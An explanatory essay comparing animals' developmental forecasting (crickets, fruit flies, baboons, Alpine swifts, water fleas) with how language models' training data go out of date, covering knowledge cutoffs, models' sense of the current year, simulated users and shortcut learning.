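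### How typical are these cases?

A *meta-analysis*, which statistically combines the results of many studies, shows what is typical better than a handful of successes can. *Weak evidence for anticipatory parental effects in plants and animals* (Uller, Nakagawa and English, 2013) combined 58 experimental studies of whether parents prepare offspring for conditions like those the parents experienced, and found only weak support. *Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects* adds that the benefits of matching were small compared with the direct effects of the offspring's own environment.

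Frankenhuis and colleagues emphasise that only 7 of the 58 studies provided or cited data on whether parents' and offspring's conditions are correlated in the wild for the species concerned. Without such data, we can't tell whether a negative result counts against the theory. If conditions do persist across generations and offspring still gain nothing from a match, the theory has failed. If conditions don't persist, natural selection would not have favoured forecasting, and a negative result is what the theory predicts.

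Research on fathers has the same problem. *Mapping the past, present and future research landscape of paternal effects* reports that nearly half of the researchers in ecology and evolution exposed offspring to the same factor as their fathers, to compare matched with mismatched conditions. It reports no known study with evidence that offspring were likely to meet their fathers' environment.

These gaps may not explain all the weak results. *Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects* reports that even where natural environments are correlated across generations, the evidence that parental effects are stronger in more stable environments is mixed and varies between traits.

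Later meta-analyses have not settled the matter. Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Transgenerational effects benefit offspring across diverse environments*, combined 139 experimental studies and reached the conclusion in their title. Critics soon disputed the data and the analysis. A parent in good health also benefits its offspring across diverse environments, so such a benefit is not in itself a sign of forecasting. MacLeod, Monestier and colleagues (2022), in *Predator-induced transgenerational plasticity in animals*, looked only at parents exposed to predators, as the crickets were. They found little evidence for any specific hypothesis, which they attributed to the variety of effects and experiments.

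### Flies that mostly reflect their upbringing

Fruit flies ought to be good candidates for forecasting their adult environment, since they grow from egg to adult in about one to two weeks. They are also cheap enough to raise that researchers can cross many early conditions with many adult ones. Min, Jang and Lee (2020), in *Thermal and nutritional environments during development exert different effects*, raised larvae of *Drosophila melanogaster* at 18, 23 or 28°C, then split the adults from each group among the same three temperatures, making nine combinations.

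Females raised at 18°C laid fewer eggs in their first five days as adults at all three adult temperatures, including 18°C. Adult temperature accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in eggs laid over those days and larval temperature for 6 per cent. The interaction between the two, which would reflect any benefit of matching larval and adult temperatures, accounted for less than 0.4 per cent and was not statistically significant.

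In a second experiment, Min and colleagues crossed four larval diets with four adult diets that differed in the ratio of protein to carbohydrate. Larval diet accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in the number of eggs laid over the first five days, and flies raised on less protein laid fewer eggs on every adult diet. Over the next five days, the share explained by larval diet fell to 2 per cent, while the share explained by adult diet rose from 7 to 67 per cent. The silver-spoon effect was therefore large but brief, as the females switched from using stores built up as larvae to what they ate as adults.

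Klepsatel, Knoblochová and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of developmental diet on reproduction and metabolism in Drosophila*, ran a similar test on flies descended from wild populations in Slovakia and India, which addresses the worry that Min's flies came from a long-established laboratory strain. They varied sugar and yeast, the flies' main source of protein. Flies raised on little yeast or a lot of sugar tended to lay fewer eggs on every adult diet. Matching the adult diet to the one they were raised on helped slightly for yeast but not for sugar.

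Klepsatel and colleagues also found a likely cause of the differences in egg-laying. Poorly fed larvae became smaller adults with fewer ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs develop, and having fewer is a handicap on any diet. When the researchers adjusted for body size or ovariole number, most of the differences almost disappeared, though the Indian flies raised on a lot of sugar still did worse.

In a recent study, *Sex-specific transgenerational effects of diet on offspring life history and physiology*, flies tended to do better when their diet differed from their grandparents', the opposite of what we would expect if their grandparents' diet had prepared them for a similar one.

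### Baboons, sheep and deer

Biologists can't assign wild baboons to a good or bad childhood, but they can follow a population for decades and compare how animals with different early lives fare in the same good and bad years. *Developmental plasticity* describes three such projects, on yellow baboons, bighorn sheep and roe deer. All three found more support for constraint than for forecasting, and overall little or none for forecasting. In general, baboons that had a poor start were not better prepared for hard times.

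Malani and colleagues agree that most studies of humans and other mammals favour constraint, but they think problems with the usual statistical test make it hard to know what to conclude from this. Two of them, Susan Alberts and Elizabeth Archie, study the baboons of Amboseli in Kenya and also co-wrote *Developmental plasticity*, so their doubts count for more than they would coming from people with a forecasting theory to defend. Still, three long-term studies of different species agree, and theory gives little reason to expect forecasting in these animals, which all live for years in places where rainfall and food vary unpredictably.

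### The chicks that did not survive

A recent study of birds found no forecasting either, and shows how easily a researcher could find it by mistake. Jarayseh, Masoero and Bize (2026), in *The role of viability selection in shaping short‐ and long‐term consequences*, studied Alpine swifts that nest under the roof of a clock tower in Biel, Switzerland. In 2003, 2004 and 2006, the researchers matched 45 pairs of broods and, a few days after hatching, swapped two chicks from one nest in each pair for one chick from the other, leaving one nest crowded and the other roomy. The experiment included 223 chicks, and the researchers followed the survivors until 2019.

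At 30 days, chicks in crowded nests were on average 10 per cent lighter than chicks in roomy ones. Their weights also varied more, because some suffered badly and others hardly at all. About 12 per cent of chicks from crowded nests came back to the colonies as adults, compared with 28 per cent from roomy nests.

As adults, however, birds from crowded nests were no smaller than the others. Over their lives they produced 1.8 times as many hatchlings, and the females laid 2.3 times as many eggs, mainly because they bred more often. Researchers who had observed only the adults might have concluded that growing up in a crowded nest benefits swifts.

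Jarayseh and colleagues argue that the weakest birds from the crowded nests had died, leaving an unusually good set of survivors. Larger chicks from both kinds of nest were more likely to return. Swifts stop growing once they leave the nest, and the length of a bird's breastbone at that point had a correlation of 0.98 with its length in adulthood. So the small chicks can't have caught up, and deaths are the best explanation of why the size difference disappeared.

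An invented example shows how this can happen without any chick getting better. Ten chicks in a gentle nest have strengths from 1 to 10, and only those at 4 or above survive their first flight. Seven survive, with an average strength of 7. If the same chicks grow up in a harsh nest, the five weakest each lose 3 points and the rest are unaffected. Five survive, with an average strength of 8.

Counting from hatching corrects for this. A rough calculation for the swifts multiplies each group's chance of returning by its relative lifetime output of hatchlings. It suggests that a chick from a crowded nest could expect about 23 per cent fewer hatchlings of its own than a chick from a roomy nest. Among females, the shortfall in eggs laid is only about 5 per cent. These figures are all uncertain because so few birds returned, and Jarayseh and colleagues advise caution about the results for adults.

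They also tested directly for forecasting by checking whether birds from crowded nests did relatively better in bad years. They rated each year by the proportion of the colony's chicks that survived to leave the nest. Better years improved hatching and fledging rates, but the two groups showed no sign of responding differently. With only 42 breeding birds, the study could have missed a modest effect. A crowded nest is also a doubtful cue to the weather years later, and swifts don't breed until they are at least two, so theory gives little reason to expect forecasting here too.

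Survivor bias can distort any crossed test. If only tough animals survive a harsh start, they may cope well with a harsh adulthood and seem to have prepared for it. This is a less likely explanation of the finch result, because survivors selected simply for toughness should do better in both kinds of adulthood, whereas early heat helped in one and did harm in the other. Survivor bias also cannot explain the silver-spoon effect in Min's flies. On the diet with the least protein, only 43 per cent of eggs produced an adult, compared with at least 76 per cent on the other diets. The adults that emerged were probably the stronger ones, yet they still laid fewer eggs, so the bias, if anything, hid part of the harm.

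### Where forecasting occurs

In these studies, the evidence that animals forecast the outside world comes mainly from cases where a direct cue predicts something that will happen soon, as it did for the crickets and the worms. Biologists have found little or no forecasting in swifts and baboons, for which the wait is years long. This fits the earlier calculation that a cue loses most of its value over a long lag unless conditions are extremely persistent.

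A short life isn't enough, though, as the fruit flies show. One possible reason is that an adult fly can leave the fruit it grew up in, so a larva's food may be a poor guide to its later diet. Another is that a larva short of protein can't build a full set of ovarioles, whatever it eats later. In many of the clearest successes, including the water fleas' armour, the cue is a smell, a sound or the presence of a predator, which can signal future conditions without depriving the animal of food. When the cue is a shortage, the damage it does may outweigh any benefit of preparing for later conditions, and may also make that benefit harder to detect.

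This pattern rests on a small number of species, and the comparison between short-lived and long-lived species is hard to interpret because biologists could randomly assign crickets, worms and flies to their conditions but could only observe wild mammals in the conditions they already had. *Developmental plasticity* proposes comparing many species, once enough of them have had a proper crossed test, to see whether forecasting is more common where the future is more predictable. That would require measuring how predictable each species' environment is, and 51 of the 58 studies that Uller and colleagues reviewed lack this information.

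## How well does training data foretell the world a model is used in?

Predictability is easier to measure for language models than for most animals, because much of the models' training text is dated. A researcher can train one model on text from 2015 and another on text from 2020, test both on text from 2022, and measure how much worse the model trained on older text performs.

Cue validity, persistence and lag apply to models with little change. Validity is how well the training data represented the world when developers collected them. The lag runs from the date of the data to the date of use, so it includes both the months developers spend training and testing the model and the time people go on using it afterward.

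Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conditions relevant to a task have a persistence of 0.97 a month and that the training data captured them perfectly. The correlation between the data and the world is then 0.69 after 12 months and 0.48 after 24. Full trust in a cue helps only while this correlation exceeds 0.5, so after about 23 months a model that relies fully on its training data does worse than one that uses only the long-run average. If the data had an initial validity of 0.8, this would happen after about 15 months.

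### How old is a model's knowledge?

Developers usually state a *knowledge cutoff*, the date when a model's training data end. The gap between cutoff and release varies. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)*, a list on a personal website, puts the cutoff of GPT-5.5 at December 2025, less than five months before OpenAI released it. It puts that of Gemini 3.5 Flash at January 2025, sixteen months before its release. With the invented persistence of 0.97, a sixteen-month lag would have reduced the correlation to 0.61 by the first day of use.

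Even an accurate cutoff gives only the date of the newest training data. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the *effective cutoff*, the date up to which a model's knowledge of a particular source is current, and found that it often differs greatly from the stated cutoff. This happens because new web crawls pick up many old pages, and developers' attempts to remove duplicates leave old versions of documents in the data. A model whose stated cutoff is this year may therefore give tax advice based on last year's rules.

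*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' effective cutoffs from their answers to 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. The questions tested facts that nobody could have predicted. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, had two such drops. It averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had a single drop in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff listed in the paper. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021.

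These scores reflect caution as well as ignorance, because developers train some models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47 per cent of the questions in its middle period and 95 per cent in the last. But *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) also found a gradual fall in accuracy when it tested models on clinical guidelines. The fall was roughly linear as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff.

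A likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models on successive months of web text and similarly found that a model's performance on the Wikipedia facts of a given month often peaked years after it had trained on that month's crawl. The most recent training data therefore have the shortest lag but give the weakest evidence, much as a single reading of its surroundings gives an animal only weak evidence.

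An outdated answer may give no sign that it is outdated. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on older, less strict American standards, expressed no uncertainty, and missed that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024.

### What year does a model take it to be?

A model could allow for the age of its training data if it could estimate that age. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured models' estimates of the present in two ways. They asked some models for the year directly. They also gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probability that the next word was a past-tense verb with the probability that it was a present or future one. The model's implied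 present is the first year for which "is" and "will" are more probable than "was".

By default, the language models tested treat the end of their training data as the present. In 13 models trained only to predict text, the implied present date was on average ten months away from the end of the data, and direct questions gave scattered answers. After developers fine-tuned models to follow instructions, the implied date and the direct answers were both within about one year of the cutoff.

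Adding the date to the prompt only partly corrects this. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo2-1B, to use a prompt that gives the current year, then tried every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7 per cent of the time. Two larger models always stated the year correctly, but Qwen3.5-27B matched it in tense for 53 per cent of years and Qwen3.5-9B for 1 per cent. Editing the weights could change the tenses, but the stated year then stayed the same.

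These figures show that in-context learning can correct a fact without correcting the habits the model learned with it. For example, a model could state the right year and still recommend software from two years ago. The figures don't show how often a date in the prompt fails in ordinary use, because most of the target years are far from the present and verb tense is a narrow test.

The date is unusually easy to forecast because it always moves forward at the same speed. If people use a model evenly between 6 and 30 months after its cutoff, a model that gives its cutoff as the current date will be wrong by 18 months on average, while one that always adds 18 months will be wrong by 6. The fact needed for this correction is available in text. The AI company Opper asked a group of 2026 models what year it was and got answers of 2024, 2025 and 2026. One response included the observations that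 developers typically deploy a model for a year or more after its cutoff and that this model's own data ran into 2025, but its final answer was still 2025.

### What lasts and what doesn't

Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models do worse on text written after their training. The Wild-Time benchmark of 2022 collected examples of the same problem from many kinds of data. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) illustrates it with a model trained once, in January 2012, that fell further and further behind one updated every month.

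In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small model on each year of three large collections of web text, which together span 2013 to 2025. They tested every model on every year and subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year, to correct for some years' text being harder than others'. The remaining error was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between them. It grew faster when the test year came after the training year, as it does in deployment, than when it came before.

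Some of this change comes from how the data is collected rather than from the world itself. The sharpest yearly shift came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the organisation that gathers the pages, widened its coverage and the number of distinct websites in the collections doubled or tripled. Similarly, an animal whose sense of smell suddenly improved might seem to have moved to a different pond. A change in data collection can therefore look like low persistence when the real problem is validity.

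Persistence also varies greatly by subject. Li and colleagues gave a model 114 monthly crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024, one at a time, and tested it after each month on material from earlier, current and later months. The table shows results for their three-billion-parameter models under the simplest update method. The numbers are log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, relative to a model trained on everything up to July 2024, so higher is worse.

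| Test material | Same month as the newest training data | Later months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| General web text | −0.011 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| News sites | −0.001 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia facts that changed | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| Wikipedia facts that did not change | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
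| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Answers about mathematics | 0.030 | 0.013 | −0.017 |

PyTorch and NumPy are both software libraries for numerical work, but NumPy dates from 1995 and PyTorch from 2016. Much of PyTorch's large penalty comes from models whose training data ended before PyTorch existed, which is a more severe failure than gradual drift. The rows also cover different spans of years, so only the large differences are informative. Mathematics shows no decay, and the oldest crawls contained the most useful web text for it. Mixing old data back into the monthly training helped with mathematics and NumPy but hurt with Stack Overflow and PyTorch, as expected from the rule for weighting cues.

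Mathematical skill also persists in more advanced models. *Test of Time* (2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics and physics questions spread over 26 months and found no consistent drop in performance after the models' training cutoffs. Some models did slightly better on the later questions. The rules of grammar are presumably as durable, although Thomas and colleagues found that the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech on the web has drifted since 2013.

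A single figure for persistence describes other features poorly. A country's president stays the same until an election, whose date is usually known years ahead, and may then change. Software version numbers only go up. The formula behind the example at the start of this section assumes that conditions vary around a fixed average. Version numbers do not, so their long-run average is an even worse guess than an old snapshot, and the best forecast continues the trend.

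The ability of AI systems is a trend of this kind, and training data mislead about it in a predictable direction. A model's training text was written before the model existed, so it describes the abilities of earlier models. A model that judged its own abilities from that text would underestimate them for as long as progress continues. Its knowledge of how people measure AI goes out of date just as quickly. A model with a cutoff in 2025 would have read that SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was a standard test of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different test.

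Test scores also go out of date. Thomas and colleagues ran 19 open models on 12 dated sets of tasks, such as classifying patents and answering biomedical questions, and used scores on older material to predict scores on newer material. The errors grew steadily with the age of the score. Using only the latest year's score cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. In the model of human childhood, the long-run average usually beat a recent cue, but the wait there was some twenty years, compared with one year here. Newer material isn't always harder. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer material when predicting scientific citations, but better when answering questions about the news.

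Better models may not solve the problem. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, FreshBench, on which newer models were more capable but often lost accuracy faster on material from after their release. This may be because a model that has learned more about a particular period loses more accuracy when that period ends.

### Do practice users resemble real ones?

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, can face a mismatch on its first day of use, even when its training data are recent. Developers commonly train and test agents with simulated users, which are other language models playing customers. If the simulated users don't behave like people, the training data have low validity, and newer data of the same kind won't help.

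*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks from an airline and a shop. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, dealt with 451 people and 31 simulated users. It succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8 per cent.

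The transcripts suggest why. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 29 and 15 per cent of people's messages. Simulated customers tended to give their details at the start and to quietly try something else when something went wrong, whereas people complained. An agent trained only with simulated customers would have little experience of vague or angry ones.

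The automatic scoring was also unreliable. It checked whether the company's database ended up in the expected state, but a correct refusal and a botched booking can leave the database in the same state. People judged 71 per cent of the conversations that failed this check to have succeeded, and 33 per cent of those that passed it to have failed or only partly succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues' participants were themselves role-playing, and most were English speakers in the United States. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the shop tasks. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score would not correct it. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage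 points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, so an agent tuned on simulated users may suit some customers much better than others.

Better simulators might close the gap, but developers would need to be able to tell which ones are better. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more lifelike, some of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall resemblance to them got worse. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one chosen agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the four simulator test suites detected it.

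Coding benchmarks have the same weakness. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain the software behind SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI. The news site The Decoder reports that they would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. The reviewers were strict, or at least inconsistent, since they accepted only 68 per cent of 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. OpenAI points out that automatic tests may also reject solutions that work, because programmers write the tests to check one particular solution. Newer models have overtaken the ones studied, but a stronger model doesn't change what the tests measure.

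### Cues that work only in training

Some cues predict the outcome almost perfectly in the training data and not at all elsewhere. If every photograph of a cow in a training set shows grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. It resembles evolutionary developmental mismatch, except that the link between cue and outcome may never have existed outside the data set.

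In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled the reliability of such a cue by adding a texture to each picture and varying the probability, p, that the texture matched the object's class. They then tested the classifiers on pictures whose texture matched a different class from the object's.

With K equally common classes, the information that the texture gives about the class, in bits, is

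log₂K + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

With ten classes, this is 0 bits when p is 0.1, because the texture then matches only as often as it would by chance. It is 1.7 bits when p is 0.75 and 3.3 bits when p is 1.

Park and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from ten fixed ways of representing an image, most taken from existing neural networks. When the texture in the training pictures gave no information about the digit, the classifiers got 62 per cent of ordinary test pictures right and 59 per cent of those whose texture conflicted with the digit. When the texture perfectly predicted the digit in training, they got 99 per cent of ordinary pictures right and 0.5 per cent of the conflicting ones, because they nearly always relied on the texture. Anyone who saw only the scores on ordinary pictures would have chosen a classifier that had learned almost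 nothing about digits.

Accuracy on conflicting pictures fell much less, to 38 per cent, when the texture indicated the correct digit only three times out of four in training. A classifier that ignores shape is then wrong a quarter of the time, so using shape can still improve its accuracy in training, which isn't possible when the texture is always right. Degrading the pictures didn't help when the texture still gave the answer, and accuracy on conflicting pictures was only 4 per cent.

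Park and colleagues also asked whether early experience has lasting effects. They trained whole networks on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with textures of varying reliability, and then continued training with a perfectly reliable texture. The table shows accuracy on conflicting pictures.

| Texture matched the object in early training | Before further training | After 1 pass through the new data | After 48 passes |
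|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Early training had a large effect, but a single pass of later training that contradicted it removed most of the benefit. The experiments used artificial textures and fairly small networks, so the reversal may happen at a different speed in large language models. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that good early training protects a model from bad data later.

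### Who corrects the forecast?

The comparison with biology is weakest on how much to trust a cue. Water fleas that grew armour too readily, or not readily enough, left fewer offspring, so natural selection adjusted the response according to what happened in the pond afterwards. Frankenhuis and colleagues conclude from mathematical models that when conditions change quickly within a lifetime, selection often favours giving recent cues more weight than old ones and learning in ways that can overwrite earlier estimates. The rule an animal inherits therefore already takes into account the harm caused by the delay between a cue and the conditions it is used to predict.

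Ordinary training gets no feedback from deployment. Gradient descent reduces the error on the training data, and developers commonly check the model on examples held out at random from the same data. Thomas and colleagues point out that this check is sound only if future examples come from the same distribution. In effect, it measures the forecast's accuracy at a lag of zero. In the invented example, training would give a perfect cue a weight of 1. After 24 months, the model's squared error would be 4 per cent higher than if the cue had not been used. The best weight for that lag, 0.48, would have made the error 23 per cent lower than not using the cue.

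Training text does cover many years, so a model can learn from it that presidents leave office and software changes. But a model that learns this doesn't necessarily learn to treat its own latest information as possibly out of date, and the estimates of the current year suggest that models don't do so by default.

Developers supply some of the missing correction. Some put the current date in the prompt, and some train models to decline questions about events after the cutoff. They can also use complaints, user ratings and failed tasks to decide what to change in the next model. This resembles natural selection acting on successive models, except that developers can work out why something failed and don't have to wait for a useful mutation.

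But feedback corrects only the failures that somebody notices. A factory manager who got outdated advice about lead might never find out, and users can be satisfied with wrong answers. Natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, whether or not anyone knows why it died. Feedback also describes the world in which the previous model was used, so it lags too.

How much that lag matters depends on the subject. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all web text up to a given date with models trained only on the last five years of it, to see which better predicted the following year's text. Across general web text, biomedical papers and scientific preprints, choosing between the two options using the most recent year's results was right 97 per cent of the time. Using five-year-old results was right only 51 per cent of the time on general web text, about the same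 as chance, but old results remained about as reliable as new ones on the biomedical papers and preprints.

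## Why do organisms stop adjusting to their surroundings?

A forecast can go out of date only if an organism commits to it before the predicted conditions arrive. If a water flea could grow or shed its armour instantly, at any age and with no trade-off, it would need to know only whether midge larvae were in the pond now. Its lag would be zero, and low persistence would do it no harm. Biologists call an imaginary organism that always fits its surroundings perfectly a "Darwinian demon". Walasek (2022) points out in *The evolution and development of sensitive periods* that none exists, although some species come closer than others. European starlings, for example, learn songs throughout their lives, while zebra finches learn them only early in life.

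The usual explanation for early commitment is that staying plastic is expensive or, past a certain age, impossible.

### Costs and limits

DeWitt, Sih and Wilson drew up the standard list of obstacles to plasticity in *Costs and limits of phenotypic plasticity* (1998). A *cost* lowers the fitness of an organism that produces a trait through plasticity, compared with one that produces the same trait regardless of its surroundings. A *limit* prevents a plastic organism from producing the best trait.

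Maintenance costs come from the machinery for detecting and responding to cues. *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity* gives the example of plants that adjust their growth to the gas ethylene. They have to make receptor proteins to detect it, which a plant with a fixed pattern of growth might not need. There would be a production cost if a flea that grew spines when it smelled midge had to use more resources to grow them than a flea that always grew identical ones. Gathering information can also be costly. A young animal that learns which foods are good has to try some bad ones, so at first it does worse than a specialist born with the right tastes. The 1998 list also includes harmful side effects of the genes behind plasticity, and less precise development.

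The most familiar limit is the time that adjustment takes. A plant that has spent weeks growing broad, thin leaves for the shade has the wrong leaves when the tree above it falls. Organisms can also respond to unreliable information. Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) found that freshwater snails grow defences in response to sunfish whether or not those sunfish eat snails. Plastic organisms may also be unable to develop traits as extreme as those of specialists. For example, a water flea that can grow either kind of head may never grow the longest spines.

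Finally, a feature added late may work less well than one built in from the start. *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022) describes a related difficulty in grey treefrog tadpoles. In an experiment by Relyea, tadpoles responded to predators throughout development with changes such as deeper tails, but older tadpoles responded less and were less able to reverse earlier changes.

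### Measuring the cost of plasticity

Growing armour takes resources, but that doesn't mean that having the *ability* to grow it does. In *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity*, Murren, Auld and colleagues (2015) argue that biologists often confuse these two demands, and separate them using three imaginary types of water flea. One always grows short spines, one always grows long spines, and one grows long spines only when it smells predators. The table adds invented offspring numbers that match the earlier example of the armoured flea.

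| Type of flea | Safe pond | Pond with midge larvae |
|---|---|---|
| Always short spines | 10 | 3 |
| Always long spines | 8 | 6 |
| Plastic | 9.5 | 5.5 |

In the safe pond, a flea with long spines has 2 fewer offspring than one with short spines, which is a cost of the phenotype. The plastic flea grows the right spines in both ponds, but in each pond it has half an offspring fewer than the specialist. That difference is the cost of plasticity, and it applies even if the flea never meets a predator.

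If the plastic flea's cue is perfect, it does better than both specialists when between 25 and 83 per cent of ponds are safe. Outside that range, one of the specialists does better. When 90 per cent of ponds are safe, for instance, matching spines to the pond would gain only 0.3 offspring over always growing short spines, which is less than the 0.5 offspring the flea loses by being plastic. Even a small loss can therefore give a specialist the advantage if one environment is rare.

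To measure the cost in real organisms, researchers usually raise many genotypes in two environments and fit an equation like this one for each environment:

fitness = a + b × trait + c × plasticity

Plasticity here is the difference between a genotype's trait values in the two environments. If c is negative, more plastic genotypes do worse than others with the same trait value, which indicates that plasticity is itself a disadvantage. A positive c indicates that inflexibility is a disadvantage.

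Van Buskirk and Steiner (2009) combined 27 such studies, covering 16 plant and 7 animal species. Murren and colleagues report that 262 of the 536 tests gave a positive coefficient, 262 a negative one and 12 zero, so plasticity was as likely to be associated with higher fitness as with lower.

Plasticity may harm some species and benefit others, even though its average effect is near zero. About 20 per cent of the tests were statistically significant in each direction, far more than chance alone should produce. But Murren and colleagues suggest less interesting explanations, including unpublished null results, small samples and repeated tests on related traits. The method can also give misleading results when a trait and its plasticity are strongly correlated, because their effects are then hard to separate.

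Biologists use water fleas to illustrate the cost of plasticity, but *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus pacificus* notes that an experiment on the defensive spines of *Daphnia pulex* found a negligible cost. Recent plant studies also found little sign of one. *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral, and Costs Are Lacking* found that plasticity neither helped nor harmed fitness. In a field experiment on monkeyflowers, *Phenotypic plasticity is broadly adaptive across an elevation gradient* found that genotypes with plastic leaf shapes did better than the others at both high and low elevation.

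### Are the costs small, or has selection already reduced them?

These studies compare genotypes that exist now. If a mutation once made some fleas plastic but severely reduced their survival or reproduction, their descendants are probably not around to measure. This is a form of survivor bias, as when earlier deaths hid the harm of crowded nests in adult swifts.

Selection can reduce the burden that a flexible response places on an organism. Murren and colleagues describe how an ancestor of baker's yeast used a single gene both to detect the sugar galactose and to digest it, so it had to keep making some of the protein even when there was no galactose. The gene was later duplicated by chance, and the copies specialised. One now detects galactose and works at a low level of activity, while the other digests it and is active mainly when galactose is present. Strictly, this reduced the burden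 of producing a particular trait, but the burden of maintaining the machinery for plasticity could be reduced in the same way.

In a different kind of experiment, researchers keep organisms in a constant environment and see whether they lose their plasticity. If plasticity reduces fitness, selection should remove it. But it may also decay through disuse, because mutations that disable it do no harm. Maughan and colleagues tested this with *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium that can form tough, dormant spores when food runs out. They grew five populations for 6,000 generations without selection for making spores, and all five lost the ability. They also measured how often mutations disabled it, and used this to calculate how quickly it would disappear through mutation alone. In four of the populations, they found no sign that selection had contributed to the loss. In the fifth, selection seemed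 to have sped it up, but the disabling mutation may simply have spread alongside a useful one.

Organisms lose an unused ability mainly through mutation, rather than selection against it, when the rate of disabling mutations exceeds the fraction by which keeping the ability lowers fitness. If mutations disable the ability in one cell in 10,000 each generation and keeping it lowers fitness by one part in 100,000, mutation causes most of the loss. Murren and colleagues conclude that weak or variable selection probably restricts plasticity more than its fitness disadvantages do.

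The bacteria show that an old ability has low costs now, after selection has had a very long time to improve it, but not that its costs were low when it first evolved. Studies of plastic traits also don't explain why other traits never became plastic. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* cites a review of experiments that moved plants between sites, in which about half of the traits showed no significant plasticity. If high costs kept those traits fixed, researchers who look for costs only in plastic traits will miss them. Present costs seem small for most of the plasticity that biologists have measured, but past costs may have helped determine which traits are plastic at all.

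Learning, the form of plasticity most like training a neural network, is probably an exception. It takes time, involves mistakes and may require a large brain, which uses a lot of energy. Murren and colleagues put the vertebrate immune system in the same category, because it also tries out many variants and keeps the ones that work.

### How a free choice can still close

If staying plastic usually has only small drawbacks, those drawbacks alone can't explain why so many individuals become less responsive with age. Over the past fifteen years, biologists have built models of when in development an organism should be most responsive. A sensitive period emerges in these models if the best strategy gives some cues more influence than others, but, as Frankenhuis and colleagues note, the models don't assume one from the start.

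In a typical model, an organism lives in one of two environments, such as a dangerous or a safe one, and inherits an estimate of how likely each is. In each period it receives a cue and updates its estimate using Bayes' theorem. It then takes one step towards a body suited to danger, takes one towards a body suited to safety, or waits. It can't undo a step, and an organism that starts late ends up with a less specialised body.

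Researchers want the best *policy*, a rule that gives the best action for every combination of cues received and steps built. They calculate it backwards from adulthood, because right and wrong steps affect fitness only then. Suppose that each right step gains one point of fitness and each wrong one loses two. In the last period of development, an organism that is 60 per cent sure of danger would expect 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 points from another step of armour, so it should wait. It should build only if it is more than two-thirds sure. Once the researchers have the best action and its expected payoff for every situation in the last period, they move back one period and rate each action by the average payoff of the situations it could lead to. They repeat this until they reach birth.

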